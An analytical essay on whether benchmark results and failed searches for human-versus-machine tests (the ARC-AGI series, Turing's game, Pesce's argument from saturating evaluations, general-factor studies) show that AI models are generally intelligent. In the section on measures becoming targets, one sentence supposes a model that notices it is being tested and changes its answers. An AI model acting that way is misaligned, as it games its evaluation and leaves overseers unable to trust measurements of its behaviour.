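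Chollet announced that OpenAI's o3 had done well on ARC-AGI-1, his first set of puzzles. A preview version scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Chollet still denied that o3 was AGI, because it failed some tasks that people find very easy. He expected o3 to score below 30% on his next set of puzzles, while a smart person would score over 95% without training.

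Pesce's argument relies on tests that have broken, whereas Chollet's criterion is about the search for new ones. Under that criterion, a broken test matters only if nobody can replace it. The criterion also excludes bad tests. A smudged eye chart that defeats a machine will defeat people too, so it doesn't tell the two apart.

One test that tells a machine apart from humans is enough to show that the machine does not meet the criterion. Showing that a machine does meet it is harder, because people can observe only that attempts to create such a test have failed, not that creating one is impossible.

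### How much a failed search shows

Suppose a separating test exists, and each attempt to find one succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is then

P(*n* failures | a test exists) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If no such test exists, every attempt is certain to fail. With *p* = 0.1 and *n* = 20, the formula gives about 0.12, so 20 failures favour "none exists" by a factor of about 8. Someone who was 50% sure that none exists should now be 89% sure. But if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success when a test does exist, the factor is 1.2 and the same person should be only 55% sure. Favouring "none exists" by a factor of 20 takes 29 failures in the first case and 299 in the second.

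Real attempts are rarely independent. Benchmark designers read the same papers, and many prefer short, on-screen tasks with answers that a computer can mark. If 20 designers belong to four schools of thought, and the members of each school either all succeed or all fail, they have made only four independent attempts. With *p* = 0.1, the factor drops from 8 to 1.5.

A blind spot that all the designers share does more damage. Suppose that, if a separating test exists, there is a 30% chance that it is of a kind none of them would ever think of. Then

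P(*n* failures | a test exists) = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ

Twenty failures now favour "none exists" by a factor of only 2.6, and even a million could not raise the factor above 3.3. Someone who started at 50% should never become more than 77% sure that none exists, unless people start searching in a different way.

It is also hard to know how many attempts people have made, because designers tend to publish the tests that separate people from machines and abandon the ones that don't. If a year passes without a new separating test, designers may have made a hundred failed attempts or none. If nobody has looked, the lack of a test isn't evidence.

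### The No Alternatives Argument

Philosophers of science have studied a similar inference. Physicists sometimes trust a theory they cannot yet test, partly because nobody has found a serious rival to it. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) uses probability theory to show that this can be reasonable.

They argue that failing to find a rival to a theory is evidence for the theory, because the failure makes it more likely that few rivals exist. This assumes that scientists fail more often when there are fewer rivals, and that a theory with fewer rivals is more likely to be right. It also assumes that the failure bears on the theory only through the number of rivals, and that scientists are not already certain of that number. In Chollet's case, the rivals are tests that tell humans and machines apart, and the theory is the claim that a machine is generally intelligent.

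The proof also assumes that the number of rivals doesn't depend on how complex the scientific problem is. Herzberg (2014) points out this assumption in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* and proves a more general theorem. The assumption is probably false for separating tests, because the remaining tests become rarer and harder to find as machines improve. If only one test is left and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of finding it, 20 failures favour "none exists" over "one obscure test exists" by a factor of only 1.1. A failed search can therefore be good evidence that separating tests are no longer common, but weak evidence that creating one is impossible.

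The main objection to the No Alternatives Argument is that it shows only that a failed search for rivals raises a theory's probability, and the rise may be tiny. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) defends the argument but accepts that it cannot be shown to provide significant support by itself. The support can be significant if earlier theories without known rivals went on to make successful predictions. The philosopher Tushar Menon objects that the support is significant only for someone who starts with implausible beliefs about how many rivals there are. *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* replies that the necessary beliefs are plausible in a successful research field.

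Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof cannot convince anyone who thinks that only observations can support a theory. This objection matters less for separating tests, since people and machines actually take them. A more relevant criticism, in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), is that "there is no alternative" is itself the result of an earlier assessment, so it is only as convincing as the standards behind that assessment. Similarly, anyone who says that no separating test exists must first decide what counts as easy for ordinary people.

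### Three tests in seven years

ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the ARC series, appeared in 2019 and told humans and machines apart for about five years. GPT-3 scored 0% on it in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024, a few months before o3 succeeded.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles in the same format that needed more steps of reasoning. Chollet's prediction about o3 was right, since the version OpenAI released scored 3%. The best entry in that year's contest reached 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). The games of ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later, and leading models scored below 1% on them. The designers had therefore found a new test that separated humans from machines each time they needed one.

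But ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months before GPT-6 Astra achieved a near-perfect score in September 2026. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a harness that preserved its reasoning and 70.3% with the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

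ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, though nobody claimed the contest's $700,000 grand prize. These systems had to run offline on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that used an openly available model to play the ARC-AGI-3 games for nine hours on a single graphics card.

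The contest results are weaker evidence of general intelligence than Astra's, because engineers built the systems for these particular tests. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* warns that such a score partly measures the engineers' intelligence. It gives the example of a harness that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

The designers' record of success gives people reason to expect a fourth separating test, but it also shows that the designers are good at finding such tests, which would make a future failure stronger evidence that none is left. Suppose the record leaves someone 80% sure that another test exists, and they think each serious attempt has a 50% chance of finding it. Two failed attempts should lower their confidence to 50%, and five should lower it to 11%. If they thought each attempt had only a 10% chance, five failures should leave them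 70% sure that a test exists.

### Two different hundred per cents

*Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) introduced the third test with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%", but the two numbers are not on the same scale.

The AI's number measures efficiency. For each level of a game that it completes, it earns

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

Here "human actions" is the number of actions the median tester needed, counting only testers who completed the level. An AI that takes 20 actions where the tester took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 40 scores about 6%. An AI that takes fewer actions than the tester can score up to 115%, which helps make up for another level in the same game on which it was slow.

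Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last a third. An AI that plays the first four levels perfectly but never finishes the fifth gets 67%. On the official leaderboard, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. An AI that always finished just before that limit would complete every game but score about 4%.

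The human score of 100% means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level of each game. They could be different people for each game, and the number of actions they took doesn't matter. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives a better idea of how one person does. It reports 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and the player completed the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of 14 finished another. ARC Prize paid testers $5 for each game they solved in a 90-minute session, which gave them a reason to give up on hard games, so more patient players might have done better.

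People were still far ahead of machines in March 2026. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games under the rule that applies to AI, many times what leading models scored then. But the same estimate suggests that machines have now overtaken the average tester, even with the standard harness, although their scores of 70.3% and 81.2% look like failures beside a human score of 100%.

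*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar complaint about the second test. It argues that the human score there should be about 53%, not the 100% on the leaderboard. For the first test, the human score of 98% came from one person who tried all 100 private puzzles. Here is how the three tests compare:

| Test | Typical time for a person | How well people did | Time until a leading model reached about 85% |
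|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 98% | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5 minutes per puzzle | about 53% | 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7 minutes per game | 42% | 5 months |

The human results were measured in different ways, so the exact figures aren't comparable. But they suggest that the designers kept the tests hard for machines partly by setting tasks that people found harder too. If so, puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI are becoming scarce, at least in the formats ARC has tried. That scarcity would be better evidence that machines are approaching Chollet's criterion than a high score on any one test, because it bears on whether new tests of this kind can still be made.

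### Whether designers can still find one

Since Astra's result in September, ARC Prize has been looking for a successor to ARC-AGI-3. It pointed out that ARC-AGI-3's games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world, and said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The new test will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

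Most people find it hard to invent things. Under Chollet's criterion, low AI scores on ARC-AGI-4 would count only if ordinary testers did well on it. Otherwise the test would separate inventors from both machines and most other people.

Epoch AI's study of its own staff's work has the same limitation. No model met the standard for an employee, but most people would fail at those tasks too. Most people would also fail at designing an AI evaluation, the task on which METR found the models' work useless that month.

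Such results matter more under a stricter definition. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Many people who couldn't do Epoch's work today could learn to do it, so a machine that couldn't learn it would fail the Foundation's definition even if it met Chollet's criterion by doing every task that people find easy.

Long tasks that ordinary people find easy may be better for telling humans and machines apart, because a difference in kind could show up over months and never appear in a 20-minute game. Most people, for example, can settle into a new job over several months, remembering what annoyed a customer in the first week and what the manager said about it. *Continual-ARC* (2026) takes a step in this direction by proposing a way to measure how a system acquires skills over a working lifetime.

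Long tests take much more of people's time, though. ARC Prize's testers spent 428 hours on 414 candidate games. If ten people spent three months learning one job, at 40 hours a week each, that single test would take about 5,200 hours, or 12 times as long. Designers will therefore probably try far fewer long tests, and failing to find one that separates humans from machines would be weak evidence that none exists.

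A test that separates humans from machines may also have little to do with intelligence. Robots might be unable to clear up a stranger's kitchen, which most people find easy, but a paralysed person can't do it either, and nobody would doubt that person's intelligence because of it. Altered photographs that fool an image-recognition program but not people raise the same problem. Gregory Kamradt, the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that we don't have AGI because there are problems that humans can do and AI cannot. That inference works only if the problems depend on intelligence and not on hands or eyes.

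By early December 2026, the ARC series no longer had a test that clearly separated leading models from ordinary people. But the search for a replacement had lasted only three months and the Foundation had not yet reported a failed attempt, so *n* in the formula was still close to zero.

### Turing's interrogators and Block's machine

The best-known search for a test that separates humans from machines is the imitation game, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950 in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. With each question, the interrogator looks for something the machine can't answer as a person would. Turing predicted that in about 50 years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

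The better the interrogator's questions, the more impressive a machine's success in this game. In spring 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute conversations judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. That same spring, specialists who had more time than the interrogators released ARC-AGI-2, a test that leading models failed almost entirely. The interrogators' failure therefore didn't rule out a test that could tell humans and machines apart.

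The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine could pass without any intelligence, however good the interrogator was. He imagined programmers writing down a sensible reply for every way a conversation of, say, an hour could go. The machine would only look up the reply to whatever the interrogator had typed so far, and Block thought it would be about as intelligent as a toaster. In terms of the No Alternatives Argument, he was attacking the second step, because no test within that hour would tell the machine apart from a human, yet the machine would not be intelligent.

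Such a machine could never be built in practice. If an interrogator could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, a conversation with 27 remarks could go in 10⁸¹ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's point was about what intelligence is, and he was right that it can't consist only of passing a test. But a machine that passes almost certainly isn't using a complete table of replies, so his example hardly weakens a pass as evidence of intelligence.

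A more realistic worry is that a machine may rely partly on memorisation from practising on similar puzzles. New kinds of task can expose this, and Chollet's criterion requires people to keep inventing them.

### Whether passing can count for nothing

ARC's designers have always said that a perfect score would not prove that a machine is AGI. Lukas Donkers, who helped create the ARC-AGI-3 games, told Push to Talk that while the test remained unsolved, "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI", but that solving it would not mean AGI had been achieved. After Astra's result, ARC Prize repeated that it was not claiming to have found AGI.

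A high score on a test isn't proof of AGI, but if low scores are evidence against AGI, high scores must be evidence for it. Suppose a general intelligence would certainly get a near-perfect score, and a narrower system would have a 30% chance of one. Someone who was 20% sure that a model was AGI should be 45% sure after seeing that score. If the narrower system had a 90% chance instead, they should be only 22% sure.

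Before Astra, Donkers would have put that chance very low. Speaking personally, Donkers predicted that only a system from a "completely new paradigm" would master the games, and that a big laboratory would not do it by spending more on computing. Anyone who held that view in the spring should have considered AGI considerably more likely in September, unless they thought Astra came from a completely new paradigm but was still not general.

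They could instead conclude that narrower systems are better at these games than they had thought. That may well be true, but revising their view this way requires new evidence, as Cronbach and Meehl said of theories that fail a prediction. Finding an easy task that depends on reasoning and that Astra fails under fair conditions would provide that evidence.

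## The argument that untestable AI must be generally intelligent

People who argue from Astra's scores reason from what a machine has done. Pesce reasons from the trouble evaluators have in finding out what machines can do. His three essays of June 2026 together give roughly this argument:

1. Psychologists have tried for 150 years to measure general intelligence in people and have not succeeded.
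2. AI evaluators are now failing too.
3. Both groups fail for the same reasons: nobody can break the property into measurable parts, tests saturate, and every measure becomes a target.
4. The best explanation is that both groups are trying to measure the same thing, general intelligence.
5. Therefore AI systems have general intelligence.

Pesce illustrates the third step with MMLU and the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Both tests lost much of their value, the SAT because pupils learned to prepare for it and MMLU because AI models learned from data that contained it. *Quacks, Ergo Duck* lists moving goalposts instead of targets among the reasons. *Why Evals are Hard* adds that AI tasks now take so long that testing a model can mean giving it the whole job.

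The first step is too strong, because intelligence tests give people stable scores even though psychologists disagree about what the scores mean. But the argument needs only the weaker claim that general intelligence is very hard to measure.

### Looking for the same thing in two places

The last step does not follow from the fourth. Suppose biologists set up cameras to photograph snow leopards on two mountains, and both attempts fail because the batteries freeze and snow covers the lenses. Even if leopards certainly live on the first mountain, the similar failure on the second is no evidence that any live there. Evaluators could likewise be looking for general intelligence in a machine that has none.

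The argument is much stronger if general intelligence causes the failures. Suppose leopards on the first mountain knock over the cameras and leave claw marks on them. If the biologists then find cameras with the same marks on the second mountain, they have good reason to think that leopards live there too. This inference follows one of Isaac Newton's rules of reasoning, which is to assign the same causes to the same effects as far as possible. Pesce seems to have a similar argument in mind when he writes that benchmarks saturate because the capability is "too general to be captured by any specific test".

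But Newton's rule can mislead. One of his own examples was the light of a kitchen fire and the sun. Both shine because they are hot, but the fire is hot because wood burns and the sun because hydrogen fuses. Similarly, two tests can both fail because everyone scores near the top, even though the high scores on one have different causes from those on the other.

### Whether general intelligence causes the failures

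General intelligence is hard to break into parts because of the concept itself, and this was true long before anyone built a language model. The concept is just as hard to define for a chess program. On its own, this difficulty is therefore about equally likely whether or not a system is generally intelligent, which means its likelihood ratio is about 1.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give a rival explanation that covers both people and machines. They argue that nobody agrees on what AGI means, and that human intelligence isn't general either. In their view, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only because other people are bad at it, and it isn't especially hard to write a program that plays far better. They also object that evaluators could never finish checking whether a system meets some definitions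 of AGI. OpenAI's definition, for example, describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so evaluators would have to test an ever-growing set of tasks.

Their claim about people seems too strong. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has objected that brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little of each. But someone can define AGI as the full range of human abilities without believing that humans are good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues' complaint about vague definitions is more convincing. It is enough to explain why testers struggle in both fields, because people will dispute every test of an unclear concept, whatever takes the test.

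Pesce could reply that the machine matters too, since evaluators can list what a chess program does but not everything a language model can do. That is evidence of breadth, but evaluators know about this breadth because they have watched models succeed at many different things, so the evidence comes from those successes.

Saturation isn't evidence of general intelligence if Pesce's explanation of it is right. In *Why Evals are Hard*, he blames it on training data that contains the tests, and says that a pass then demonstrates memorisation, which a narrow system can do as well as a general one. Saturation would support his argument better if the tests were sound, because high scores would then be evidence of ability.

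The history of the SAT also counts against his argument. By his account, perfect scores were rare for sixty years, until test preparation improved. The pupils had general intelligence the whole time, so it can't explain why their scores changed.

AI systems that nobody considers generally intelligent have saturated tests too. Researchers released GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, in 2018, and programs overtook its human baseline about a year later.

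Measures become targets when people have something to gain from a good result. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and fully cut pollution only during the test. The intelligence this took was the engineers'. AI companies optimise for benchmarks because, as Pesce says, scores affect customers, investors and now regulators. They would have the same motives if they sold a narrow product. A model that worked out for itself that it was being tested and changed its answers would show some ability of its own, but Pesce's examples concern what companies do.

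When AI models are given long tasks, the evidence of their ability is again their success on shorter ones. Task length looks like better evidence because nobody would give a month's work to a model that couldn't do an hour's. The length and expense of a test are not evidence of general intelligence by themselves, since finding out whether a drug is safe to take for ten years also takes about ten years.

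Pesce's three reasons also overlap. Companies' pursuit of high scores is one cause of saturation, so counting both means partly counting the same evidence twice. Suppose each reason were three times as likely if AI systems have general intelligence as if they don't. If the three were independent, together they would favour general intelligence by a factor of 27, which would raise a 20% belief to 87%. If they amounted to a single piece of evidence, the factor would be 3 and the belief would rise to 43%. A factor of 1.2 seems closer to the truth, because narrow systems and even cars often produce the same failures, and it would raise the belief to 23%.

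### What happened at Brown

Pesce opens *Evaluating Intelligence* with a Brown University economics class that averaged 96 on a take-home exam and 48 on an in-class exam. Gioino (2026) reports the same averages in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* and interviews the professor, Roberto Serrano.

In March 2026, Serrano set his first take-home exam in 34 years at Brown, because a shooting on campus in December had left quite a few students too traumatised to sit in a classroom. Students were not allowed to consult books, and Serrano made the questions harder than usual. Even so, 40 of the 86 students got full marks, and the average was well above the 65 to 80 of earlier years. When the graders gave the questions to ChatGPT, it produced a convoluted proof for a problem that has a much simpler one. They found the same argument in dozens of students' answers.

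Pesce writes that the same students took both exams, but only 59 of them took the final. Gioino says that 27 students dropped the course after Serrano confronted the class. According to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*, 18 dropped it and nine skipped the final. Their absence can't explain the lower average. Even if all 27 had scored 100 on the midterm, the 59 who stayed would still have averaged about 94 on it. Only two of the 59 came within 10% of their midterm score on the final.

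Pesce also calls the difference between 96 and 48 "the measure of what artificial intelligence contributed". But an honest class would probably have averaged 65 to 80 on a midterm of normal difficulty, so AI may have added only 16 to 31 points. This midterm was harder, so the figure may be somewhat higher. The rest of the drop could have come from differences between the two exams, or from students learning little because ChatGPT did their work. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* mentions two large studies in which scores on supervised exams fell sharply where students relied on AI for homework.

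The take-home exam failed because Serrano didn't know whose work he was grading. A leaked answer key with an odd proof in it would have caused the same problem. The average would have risen sharply, dozens of students would have submitted the odd proof, and scores would have collapsed in the classroom, yet nobody would call the answer key intelligent. Once Serrano knew who was answering, he could measure what they knew. The graders had also recognised ChatGPT's proof, which counts against Pesce's claim that tests can no longer tell human intelligence from artificial intelligence.

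ChatGPT answered new questions from an advanced course, which an answer key can't do. The quality of its answers is good evidence that it can do mathematical economics, but that evidence would be just as strong if every student had been honest and Serrano had given ChatGPT the exam himself.

### Octopuses, companies and cars

Many other things are hard to measure, including octopus intelligence. About two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, octopuses mostly live alone, and puzzles that suit rats or monkeys may not suit them. Biologists conclude from these difficulties that they don't know exactly how intelligent octopuses are, not that octopuses are as intelligent as people.

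Pesce could fairly answer that octopus tests fail for different reasons, since octopuses don't keep getting full marks. His reasons apply better to companies. Analysts disagree about what makes one company smarter than another, executives manipulate the figures that investors watch, and it may take years to find out whether a strategy works. But companies are made up of intelligent people, so he might accept that a company is intelligent too.

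Car safety is a harder case for him. Experts can disagree about how to divide it into parts and how much each part should count. Many new models get the top rating in crash tests, and manufacturers can strengthen exactly those parts of a car that the tests hit. All three of his reasons for test failure therefore apply to cars, which have no general intelligence. If someone replies that nobody was trying to measure intelligence in the car, then the conclusion depends on what the testers were trying to measure, not on why the tests failed, and trying to measure a property doesn't make it exist.

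### The general factor in AI scores

A statistical argument might seem to support Pesce's conclusion better. If AI benchmark scores have a general factor, as people's test scores do, perhaps machines have general intelligence in the same sense.

AI models' benchmark scores do have a general factor. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a factor that explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 4,000 openly available models, also found a strong general factor, along with smaller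 factors for particular benchmarks.

The factor is so strong partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. If a school tested pupils aged six to eighteen together, scores in spelling and arithmetic would correlate strongly because older pupils do better at both. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, which is still high.

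Bigger models also tend to do better on tests of all kinds. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises consistently with a model's number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) warns that correlated benchmarks may measure only a combination of model size and amount of training data, which may or may not be the same as intelligence.

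Size explains only part of the correlation between tasks, however. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 19 tasks and found that allowing for size lowered their average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. But whether one factor dominated depended on how Kearns modelled the relationship between ability and scores. When Kearns assumed a straight line, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Under an S-shaped curve, which is more realistic near the top and bottom of a scale, that factor split into two, which explained 41% and 36%. The split was almost the same whether or not the analysis included size.

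Krakauer argues that the general factor is now weakening. Its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among models from the next six months. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models are specialising. A revised version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) goes further and concludes that larger models are not on a path towards general intelligence.

Seven models in each period is a small sample for this conclusion. The later models also had higher average scores (80% against 59%), which left less room for them to differ. Smaller differences tend to shrink correlations, as they probably did among Wissler's Columbia students. A still lower figure of 64%, for models from late 2024 onwards, comes from only four models and a slightly different set of benchmarks.

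Krakauer also reports that skills trade off against each other. With the general factor removed, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks are negative, and the average is −0.24. But removing this factor is close to subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its average on some tests has to be below it on others. With five tests, the correlations would average about −0.25 even if skills did not trade off. We can learn about the models only from which skills go together, such as advanced mathematics with science.

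The general factor also describes how models differ from one another, not how able they are, so a collection of very weak models could have a strong general factor. Krakauer mentions evidence for a general factor in mice, and nobody takes this to mean that mice have the full range of human abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses the same statistics on language models and calls the analogy with psychology "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

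People and models can also find different things hard. Haznitrama and colleagues used a game in which players open boxes to find hidden tokens and try not to reopen boxes they have ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves, and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a description in words. Only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tended to struggle with the same versions of the tests as people. These were among the strongest of the ten, so later models may resemble people more closely.

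A strong general factor is a problem for Pesce because it means that one number summarises much of how models differ on benchmarks, so at least this part of AI measurement is working. It works less well for identifying the very best models. After Hardy and colleagues corrected for noise, only one of the models in a leaderboard's top 1% stayed there, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth.

### What is left of the argument

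Pesce could repair his argument by adding a premise that some kinds of test failure are much more common with generally intelligent systems than with narrow ones. The best candidate is a failure in which models reach the top of sound tests, with new questions, in many unrelated subjects. The argument would then be:

1. AI models have outgrown sound tests of many unrelated abilities.
2. A generally intelligent system is much more likely to do this than a narrow one.
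3. Therefore the failure of these tests is evidence that the models are generally intelligent.

If a generally intelligent system were four times as likely as a narrow one to outgrow all these tests, seeing a model outgrow them should raise a 20% probability that it is generally intelligent to 50%.

The second premise is plausible, because memorising the answers to a chemistry test shouldn't help a model to plan a journey. But the repaired argument leaves out leaked questions, training for the test and confusion about who wrote the answers, which are the failures that Pesce describes in most detail. It also depends on measurement having worked, because evaluators must know that the tests were sound, so its evidence is the models' high scores rather than the saturation of the tests.

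This makes it a direct argument for AGI, like Eddy Chen and colleagues' argument from the breadth and depth of what AI systems can do. Goldfeder and colleagues blame such claims on confusion about what AGI means, and the results so far leave room for disagreement. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, mastered unfamiliar games but fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee. Still, new results can strengthen or weaken a direct argument. Failing a fair test of something most people find easy would weaken the case for calling a model generally intelligent, whereas under Pesce's original argument, evaluators could strengthen that case by writing worse tests.
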